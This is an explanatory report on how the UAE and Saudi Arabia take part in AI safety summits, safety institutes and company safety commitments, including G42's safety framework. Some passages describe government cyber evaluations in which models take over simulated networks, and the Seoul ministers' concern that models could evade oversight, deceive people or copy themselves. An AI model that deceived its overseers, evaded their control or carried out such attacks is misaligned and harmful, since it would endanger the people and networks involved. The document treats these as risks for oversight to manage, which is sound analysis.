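# The UAE and Saudi Arabia in international AI safety institutions and summits

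## The summits, the safety institutes and the two Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have taken part in international diplomacy on AI safety since it took its present form in November 2023. That month, they joined 26 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI summit, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Further summits have been held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the next two are planned for Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028. Several governments have also set up technical bodies that test AI models, and older organisations such as UNESCO have added work on AI. The two Gulf states belong to some of these bodies and not to others. How much membership means depends on what it obliges a government to do.

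### Frontier AI and the first summit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose abilities could cause severe harm. A general-purpose model can write software and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow one might only read X-rays. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it two years later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also uses a moving boundary, covering models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm.

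Britain called the meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of such models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The governments said they should act together because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict, and because the risks cross borders. A model trained in California can help an attacker anywhere. The governments worried about both deliberate misuse and models that escape human control, most of all in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also wanted the talks to continue. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the first day, named South Korea and France as the next hosts.

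A summit declaration is a non-binding text that governments endorse at a summit. The wording of the Bletchley Declaration makes this fairly clear. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". The text comes closest to asking for action on national safety policies, but even there the governments accept that approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. It sets no deadlines, inspections or penalties, whereas a treaty would normally contain duties and a procedure for ratifying them. A government that endorsed the declaration and then did nothing would have broken no rule in it, though critics could quote the text against that government.

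The next day, a smaller group went beyond agreeing that a danger exists and agreed to help measure it. In a separate statement from the UK government (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Neither Gulf state is on that list, but this is weak evidence of reluctance, because the host may not have asked them.

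### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain announced the first one a week before the Bletchley summit. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, add a third task, passing information between governments, companies and researchers. They also note that most institutes have no direct power to regulate.

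The central activity is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities. Some evaluations are automated question sets. In others, experts try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour (red-teaming), or researchers measure how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. A model that passes is not necessarily safe. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warn that developers can train a model on the test material, and that a small change to a product can make an earlier result irrelevant.

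A British evaluation from April 2026 shows the whole procedure. The AI Security Institute, as Britain's safety institute has been called since February 2025, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic.

According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute received early access to Mythos to assess whether it represented a real jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks and, if so, where the risk lay. The institute had run the same kinds of test on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

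The institute then ran two kinds of test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. In the harder kind, a model attacks a simulated network. One simulation, a company network called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps in sequence to take over, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos did not finish a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is little evidence of how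 well it can attack industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute then published its findings and their limits. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore evidence about small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

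Developers largely decide for themselves what to do with such a result. They can fix the model, delay the release, restrict who may use it, or carry on. The Mythos report recommends basic security measures to organisations that run computer networks, namely installing security updates, controlling access and keeping logs. It requires nothing of Anthropic. Some developers publish outside findings in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, has sections on the British institute's evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and monitorability (how well people can follow what it is doing).

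A newer test shows how much governments depend on the developer's cooperation. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had taken over a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur recounts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model never succeeded. However, a set-up error started the models deeper inside the network than the testers had intended. The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so a government that wants to know what a model can do without its safeguards needs either the developer's cooperation or a law requiring access.

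### Testing, regulation and ethics guidance

Testing bodies, regulators and bodies that write ethics guidance can all be useful, but governments often describe the work of all three as "AI safety", which makes it easy to credit a country with one when it has only another. If a model could take over a small company's network, a testing body that learned of this could publish the finding and warn people. A regulator with the right powers could order the developer to fix the model or keep it off the market. An ethics body could recommend that developers consider such harms, in general terms and usually without having examined any particular model. ICAIRE, Saudi Arabia's UNESCO-affiliated centre in Riyadh, works on AI ethics.

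Safety oversight is the standard for judging what the two governments have built. It means a public body's ability and legal power to test AI models, obtain information from developers and require changes. A state may have skilled testers who lack legal power, or a strict law but nobody who knows how to run an evaluation.

Even Britain, which started the summits, does not fully meet this standard through its institute. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems team's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appears under the name of "a research organisation" within a government department. That organisation can clearly test models, but its early access to them goes back to commitments that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The European Union comes closer, because its AI Safety Unit belongs to the office that implements the EU's AI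 Act. Kore and Dhawan report a dispute over whether institutes without regulatory powers help at all. Some critics suspect that governments use them to put off stricter rules, while defenders reply that good rules depend on the technical knowledge institutes supply. It would be unfair to fault the UAE or Saudi Arabia for lacking something that most members of the safety institutes' network also lack, and fairer to compare each with what it could have built by now.

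### Why these two states matter

Advanced AI runs in data centres, and electricity increasingly limits how many a country can have. The industry therefore measures the largest sites by the power they draw. Both Gulf states have energy and money, and both are building data centres.

The UAE's main project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, accounts for 1 gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building this phase with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other foreign partners. People often confuse the campus with its first phase, as The National points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At full load, the first phase would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now. The full campus would increase national electricity consumption by a quarter.

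Much less has been built. By August 2026, builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt data-centre buildings, each a fiftieth of the full plan, and were fitting them out, according to an executive of the data-centre company Khazna in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The company expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year. In October, everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

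Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread the project's later phases over several sites and put some facilities underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

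Saudi Arabia started later. Its national AI company, Humain, has the first 100 of a planned 360 megawatts under construction at Oxagon, part of the Neom development. Operations should begin in stages from the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. A separate programme with Nvidia would bring up to 84 megawatts of equipment and about 27,000 Nvidia chips to the kingdom. An unnamed American customer is to take 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

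Such buildings could give a government a lot of influence over AI safety, because a state controls the land, the power supply and the law on its own territory and could make testing a condition of using them. But the chips and many of the tenants are foreign, which may limit that influence. The UAE obtained access to advanced American chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, so Washington also has a say in what happens at the site. "We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A government in that position could still ask its tenants for test results, but it would be asking as a partner that also needs them to stay.

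Ownership also complicates safety regulation, because an Emirati or Saudi regulator would have to examine companies that belong to the state or to the ruling family's inner circle. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain.

The two countries want to build AI models as well as host other people's. In the UAE, the company Core42 has produced Jais, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has produced K2 Think. The UAE's AI minister told a conference that the country offers its models to countries that cannot build their own (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says his company is also developing models. Exporting models would give each government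 a direct responsibility that it does not have when it only hosts them, because the developer would fall under its own law.

That Emirati minister is Omar Al Olama, who oversees AI, the digital economy and remote work, and most often speaks for the UAE on AI abroad. The UAE appointed its first AI minister in 2017. An agency, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), represents Saudi Arabia in most AI forums under its president, Abdullah Alghamdi.

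### Timeline

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park; both Gulf states endorse the declaration.
- May 2024: at the Seoul summit, AI companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to set risk thresholds and publish safety frameworks.
- November 2024: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network") first meets, in San Francisco, with neither Gulf state among its founding members.
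- February 2025: France hosts the Paris summit.
- 2026: India hosts the New Delhi summit.
- 2027: Switzerland is to host the Geneva summit, with the UAE as a partner.
- 2028: the UAE is to host the summit.

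## What the summit declarations ask of the states that signed

The UAE has endorsed a declaration at each of the four AI summits so far. Saudi Arabia has done so at three, and is missing from the list of signatories published in Paris. The declarations differ in how much they commit governments to do and how plainly they describe severe dangers from AI, which some hardly mention. Ministers took on the most in Seoul in May 2024, while the governments that met in New Delhi in February 2026 took on very little that concerns safety.

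"Signing" is an imprecise term for how states joined these declarations, which no state ratified. The Bletchley text lists "countries represented", and the New Delhi text lists "endorsing countries".

| Text | Date | Signatories | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Severe risks | What states undertake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Catastrophic" harm through misuse or loss of control | To write national policies based on risk and support shared research |
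| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | No | No particular danger named | To coordinate safety research and testing, and develop a network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | To set up risk frameworks, promote outside evaluations, share tests and propose risk thresholds |
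| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | None | To continue work on transparency and information integrity |
| New Delhi declaration | 19 February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | None; "potential security aspects" | To recognise voluntary measures and a shared collection of tools |

### Bletchley: national policies and public expertise

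At Bletchley, the governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each write their own policies in response. The UK government's published text suggests that those policies should include more openness from the companies that develop frontier models, ways of measuring and testing the models, and "relevant public sector capability". In practice, that capability means having officials who can tell whether a company's claims about its model are true, and a small state could start with a handful of engineers.

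The governments also agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. In most signatory countries, this shifts some of the responsibility from the state to private companies. In Saudi Arabia and the UAE, part of it returns to the state because state investors own stakes in Humain and G42.

The Bletchley Declaration was easy to join. China and the United States both endorsed it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The Emirati and Saudi signatures show that both governments were willing to say publicly that frontier AI is dangerous, but little about what either planned to do next.

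### Two groups of signatories in Seoul

Two groups of countries issued texts at the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, leaders issued the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They represented the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UAE and Saudi Arabia joined only the ministerial statement.

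Accounts of the summit often mention only one of the two groups. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts only 11 signatories for Seoul. That figure matches the leaders' group and leaves out the longer list of ministers.

The Statement of Intent covers the practical work of testing. Its signatories want their technical methods to be compatible so that one country can use another's results. They may share information about the capabilities and risks of particular models, monitor harms and safety incidents, and exchange evaluations or build them jointly. They also aim to develop an international network for this work, and the Network first met six months later.

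The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the same group as having agreed at Bletchley to work together on testing. The Gulf states' absence in May 2024 therefore reveals little new about their attitude.

The ministers' list differed from the Bletchley list, however. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed in the ministerial statement, although Ireland belongs to the EU, which is. Mexico and New Zealand were new. Both Gulf states endorsed the ministerial statement, a more demanding text that China did not join.

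### The dangers that ministers named in Seoul

The ministers were much more specific than the governments at Bletchley. They accepted that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" distinguishes a model that helps an untrained person past steps where they would otherwise fail from one that only repeats what is already in a textbook.

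The ministers also accepted that a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight could pose a severe risk. A model might get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy itself and adapt without permission. A government that took this seriously would need to know whether a model can deceive its operators when told to and whether it does so unprompted.

The statement also outlines a risk assessment. An official could first examine what the model can do and tends to do, then its safeguards and how well they withstand deliberate attack, its likely uses and misuses, the larger system that contains it, and the number of people it reaches.

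The wording is softer on what governments will do. The ministers "are committed" to several things in the passages on innovation and education, such as making AI resources more widely available, but in the passages on safety they only "recognize", "affirm", "plan" and "aim". They also acknowledge "different domestic capacities" in the preamble, which any government with few experts can use as an excuse.

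Three of the safety undertakings are specific enough to check, but the ministers set up no procedure for checking them. They did not ask one another for progress reports, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text reviews what anyone did. The summit record alone therefore cannot show whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia fulfilled the undertakings. It is still possible to work out what each one requires of the two states, what would count as evidence, and how other signatories compare.

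### Risk frameworks and outside evaluations

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from the design, development, deployment and use of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. Because this includes deployment and use, the paragraph applies to the UAE and Saudi Arabia even though the leading models come from California. It covers only models that are "commercially or publicly available", so a model that a company keeps for its own use would fall outside it.

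The ministers did not define "framework". A law would clearly count, and published guidance probably would too. A convincing framework would treat frontier models as a separate category, identify the severe risks the government intends to manage, and make a public body responsible. Even an ambitious national plan for adopting AI would not do this, and neither would a list of general principles such as fairness and privacy. Such principles can be valuable, but they do not help an official decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

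The second part of the paragraph covers only models developed in a signatory's own jurisdiction that could pose severe risks. For these models, the ministers recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", in which someone other than the developer tests the model. Whether this applies to the Gulf states yet depends on how capable their own models are, but a government can hardly know that a domestic model poses no severe risk unless someone has tested it.

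The word "developed" is also unclear, which matters in practice for the UAE because of its planned campus. If an American company trained a frontier model at Stargate UAE, the company and most of its researchers would be in the United States, but the computers would be in Abu Dhabi. The ministers did not say which country should then promote the outside evaluation, and each government could reasonably say the other was responsible.

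Among the other signatories, the EU has gone furthest on frameworks, with its binding AI Act, and Britain has gone furthest on published evaluations. Neither effort began with the Seoul summit. CSIS traces the AI Act to a 2020 European Commission white paper, and Britain announced its institute before the first summit. China, which is not a Seoul signatory, has announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, CSIS reports, though it works differently from the American and British institutes.

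It is hard to find any effect of the statement in these cases, even where a government performs well, because the strongest signatories had started earlier for their own reasons and a country outside the agreement also acted. If the UAE or Saudi Arabia adopted a framework for frontier models, that would be good evidence of an interest in oversight, but weaker evidence that a summit declaration had led to the framework.

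### Sharing tests

In paragraph 1.6 the ministers "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. An evaluation dataset consists of questions or tasks and a method of scoring the answers. Good ones are expensive to make. Questions about dangerous biology, for instance, require biologists who know which steps are difficult, and it would be wasteful for 27 countries to hire them separately.

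Sharing such material also carries risks. Developers might train their models on it, and a question about making a weapon may itself contain information that should not circulate. The phrase "as appropriate" allows for these concerns, but it also allows a government to share nothing if it prefers.

The ministers wrote that they would act through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". The UAE and Saudi Arabia can therefore meet this undertaking without a safety institute, and being outside the Network does not breach it. SDAIA could take part for Saudi Arabia and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence for the UAE, so neither government can say that it must first create a new institution.

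In the ministerial statement, ministers recognised a need for testing methods that account for different cultures and languages. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were the only Arab signatories, so Arabic is the obvious place for them to begin. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Arabic, and testers who work mainly in English could miss this. A good set of Arabic safety tests would cost very little compared with a data centre, and every other signatory could use it.

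A published dataset would show that a state had contributed to such sharing. But governments may share confidentially, so a state that has published no dataset may still have contributed.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are best compared with the other states that signed only the ministers' text. Ten of the 27 signatories had also endorsed the Statement of Intent, which set out plans to build evaluations together. The remaining 17 also include Chile, India, Israel, Kenya, Rwanda and Switzerland, and it would be unfair to expect all of them to match Britain. But few of them are building data centres on the scale of the UAE's, and a country with that much money for AI has less reason than Rwanda to cite a lack of capacity.

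### Risk thresholds before Paris

Only the third undertaking has a deadline. In paragraph W3 of the statement, the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

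A threshold is a limit agreed in advance. For example, a government might decide that a model crosses the threshold if tests show that people with no scientific training can use it to complete the hardest steps in producing a dangerous virus. The developer would then need stronger safeguards before going ahead. Agreeing on the threshold early makes it harder to play down the test results once a profitable model is ready.

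Setting the threshold is also difficult. Someone has to choose the tests, decide how much help from a model is too much, and judge whether a safeguard is good enough. Ordinary, useful models will cross a threshold that is too low, while one that is too high will give warning only after the danger has arrived. The ministers may have been too optimistic that 27 governments could agree on proposals in that time.

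The leaders' statement from Paris contains no threshold and no definition of a dangerous capability. Its signatories only note the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. The New Delhi declaration has no threshold either. Ministers had meant proposals to be considered at a summit, and officials may have drafted some, but none appear in either text.

The ministers at Seoul had also looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI before the Paris summit. The report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out a week before the summit. Many of the companies that had made promises at Seoul also kept them in time, according to CSIS, but the governments' collective proposals did not appear in the leaders' text. That omission is not a particular failing of the Gulf, since the UAE and Saudi Arabia share responsibility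 for it with the EU and 25 other countries, including the two that had hosted the first summits.

### Paris, without Saudi Arabia

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries. CSIS thinks the larger attendance made consensus much harder. French officials wanted to talk about investment and the benefits of AI, and safety was no longer the central topic.

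The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and international cooperation. On safety, the signatories commend the work at Bletchley and Seoul and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to do further work on transparency. They do not mention weapons or the loss of human control. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

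The most concrete project in the text is a platform to support AI in the public interest, with money and technical help for countries that need them. Nine countries founded it, and the UAE was not among them.

Signing therefore required almost nothing of the UAE, and it may have been good for business. The French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) lists, among the investments France announced around the summit, €50 billion from MGX, an Emirati investment company, for a campus and data centre in France with a capacity of up to one gigawatt. With that much at stake in France, the UAE government had a reason to endorse the host's text whatever it thought about AI risk. It does not seem to have publicized its signature much at home. The state news agency's report, published by Aletihad as *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), named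 China, France and India among the signatories but did not mention the UAE.

Saudi Arabia is not on the list of 11 February 2025, but it could have signed later. The Élysée, the French president's office, said that more countries could still sign, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day. The first English list also contained mistakes: it named Estonia twice and left out Cambodia. But Saudi Arabia is also missing from two versions that have the correct 58 countries, the AI Action Summit's French-language *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) and the Canadian government's copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement.

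In May 2025 the French foreign ministry gave a higher total, 64 countries and international organisations, without naming them all. Other states may have joined, but the February list also reaches 64 if one counts its 58 countries and six of its organisations: the UN, UNESCO, the European Commission, the African Union Commission, the OECD and the Council of Europe. This count leaves out the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that the OECD hosts. The later total is therefore not evidence that Saudi Arabia signed, although only a full list of names could rule it out.

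The reasons for its absence are harder to establish. The United States and Britain also declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. Declining to sign therefore does not show whether a government wanted more safety or less.

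Saudi Arabia may have shared either view, or its officials may not have cleared the text in time. Objections to human rights language are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the kingdom had accepted such language at Bletchley and in Seoul. The Paris text adds gender equality, but calling this the obstacle would be a guess. Six of the 27 countries that backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UAE is the only Gulf monarchy on the Paris list.

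Saudi Arabia's missing signature on the Paris statement makes little difference to safety oversight, because the statement would not have required it to test a model, ask a developer for information or write a rule.

### New Delhi: more signatures and a weaker text

India's foreign ministry lists 92 endorsements of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, from 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both endorsed it, as did China, Russia and Iran. The United States and Britain also endorsed it, after refusing to sign the declaration in Paris.

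The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI. It covers safety in two short paragraphs under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", without using the words "safety" or "risk". Governments wrote that it remained important to better understand "potential security aspects", but did not specify them. Ministers in Seoul had written of "severe risks" and described a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

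The two texts also differ on who should act. The ministers in Seoul gave governments a role in setting up frameworks and promoting outside evaluations. In New Delhi the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". A government could use the last phrase to justify either passing a safety law or having none. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration but not in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although the Seoul statement was no more binding.

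The passage contains one practical project, the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices. It could help countries that cannot afford to develop their own tests. However, the signatories only "recognize the development" of it and do not commit to contributing to it or using it. If SDAIA or an Emirati university added a serious set of Arabic tests, that would be better evidence of the Saudi or Emirati government's interest in safety than its endorsement is.

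One argument for accepting a weak text is that an agreement without the United States or China leaves out the countries where most of the leading developers work. India got both to endorse the same declaration, along with dozens of countries that had not taken part in the earlier ones. Governments that keep meeting may also agree to more later, perhaps after a serious accident. Many of the new signatories have no frontier developers, so detailed rules on testing might have seemed irrelevant to them.

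But this breadth left the New Delhi declaration with less substance, so each signature is weaker evidence of a government's position. A government that opposes all public oversight of AI companies could endorse the declaration, because nothing in the text conflicts with that view. The same government would have had more trouble signing the Seoul Ministerial Statement, because it would have had to accept that frontier models could help people make chemical weapons and that managing such risks was partly its own job. Signing the Seoul statement still required little of governments, but it reveals slightly more about their positions than signing the New Delhi declaration, which reveals almost nothing.

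The declarations also changed in an odd direction, given how the technology was developing. In Seoul, ministers had called for more evidence about models that can act largely on their own. Britain's institute published such evidence, its Mythos results, two months after the New Delhi summit, but the latest declaration no longer mentioned the subject.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia remain signatories to the 2024 ministerial statement, which the New Delhi declaration does not withdraw. The statement gives them a role in managing severe risks from frontier models, including foreign models used on their territory. It is more than two years old, and neither government has since endorsed a summit declaration that goes as far.

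## Safety promises made by companies in the two states

At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to set their own risk thresholds for frontier AI. Ministers, who issued their statement the next day, also hoped to agree on thresholds, but the later summit declarations contain none. Two of the 16 companies were Emirati. They were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models. No Saudi company signed. G42 published a detailed safety framework by the deadline, which was the Paris summit. The Technology Innovation Institute had not published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

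### What the companies promised in Seoul

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a company first assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, gives the steps in full.

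The company then describes how it will keep each risk below its threshold. It might change how the model behaves or protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it). It also decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

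The companies agreed to publish all of this in a safety framework before the Paris summit and to report publicly on how they carry it out. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but they should share these with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered.

Each company judges for itself whether a model's remaining risk is below the threshold, and nobody can enforce the promises. The promises also cover only frontier models, so a developer whose models are well behind has little to do beyond publishing a framework. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet given Britain's institute that access (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make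 voluntary safety commitments*).

*UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) reported the two Emirati signatures the same day. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records its last additions on 7 February 2025.

### How G42's framework works

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised on it. The framework applies to G42's own models, not to the OpenAI models that G42 expects to host at Stargate UAE.

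METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes G42's framework at length. G42 monitors two dangerous capabilities, biological and cyber. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons that would do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage", whether or not the target is secured.

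The biological threshold is easier to test than the cyber threshold, because researchers can give the model to beginners and see how far they get. Testing the cyber threshold requires first deciding what "critical damage" means. Careful readers of G42's wording could disagree about whether Claude Mythos Preview, which had partial success against a small simulated network, has reached that threshold.

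G42's framework has no threshold for loss of human control, although the ministers in Seoul had named it as a possible severe risk. In a press release on PR Newswire, G42 described the framework as including thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". But METR finds only the biological and cyber thresholds, and G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation on its website as "potential future additions".

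G42 tests its models in two stages. It first runs a model through public and in-house question sets. If the model scores lower on the public sets than an outside model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This is a sensible way to save effort for a company whose models trail the leading ones, but it relies on the outside model's developer having tested that model properly.

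If the first stage cannot rule out a dangerous capability, G42 studies the model in depth. Its testers try to draw out everything the model can do by rewording requests, training it further or giving it tools, and they try to overcome its refusals. Tests that skip these steps can badly underestimate what a model can do. G42 says it "may" also test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages.

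The safeguards come in four levels, with one scale for misuse and another for theft:

| Level | Protection against misuse of a released model | Protection against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; open release possible |
| 2 | A determined person cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful attacks; live monitoring and filtering of requests | Criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights; access controls and simulated attacks |
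| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them; phased release | Security withstands concerted attempts with state support; encryption and access that needs more than one person |
| 4 | Safeguards withstand concerted attempts with state support | Security withstands concerted attempts with state support; "maximum" measures |

The two highest levels of protection against theft set almost the same goal, so it is unclear when a model would need level 4.

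### A model that crosses the biological threshold

Suppose G42 trains a model to help laboratory scientists in English and Arabic. In the first stage of testing, it beats every outside model known to be below the biological threshold, so G42 cannot presume it is safe. In the second stage, testers remove its refusals and find that the model has crossed the threshold, because people with one introductory biology course can use it to plan the production of a dangerous virus and correct their mistakes.

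G42 would then need stronger safeguards, apparently level 2 on both scales, since the framework gives level 3 as an example of what a later, higher threshold would require. The company would filter requests, monitor use and secure the weights. It would also have to give up any plan for an open release, which its website mentions only at level 1. This could hurt the company, because Emirati developers have built much of their reputation on models that anyone can download. But G42 could not recall the weights after publishing them, and users could retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

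If G42's safeguards cannot reach the necessary level against misuse, the company must restrict the model's deployment. If they cannot reach the necessary level against theft, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The deployment rule is weaker than the promise in Seoul, because G42 could still provide a restricted model to selected customers. G42 could argue that a few vetted laboratories might use such a model safely, but it would be choosing those laboratories itself.

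The company would also add a more advanced threshold to the framework. It did not define that threshold when it published the framework, so it would have to define it after learning that it had a dangerous model. Waiting until then loses part of the benefit of agreeing on thresholds early.

### Who checks G42

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework, reviews G42's most capable models and investigates possible breaches. According to Aletihad, the board has four members, all G42 executives. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads it, and the other members are the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board reports serious breaches to the company's Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves any change to the framework.

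G42 promises outside checks as well, but describes them inconsistently. Under the framework, an annual external review is meant to assess whether the framework is adequate and how G42's practices compare with industry standards. According to the press release, the reviews are meant "to ensure compliance". A reviewer could judge the framework adequate without checking whether G42 follows it. The company also promised annual transparency reports, the first of which would have been due by early 2026. A report that named the models tested, gave the results and identified the outside reviewer would be much better evidence than the framework itself.

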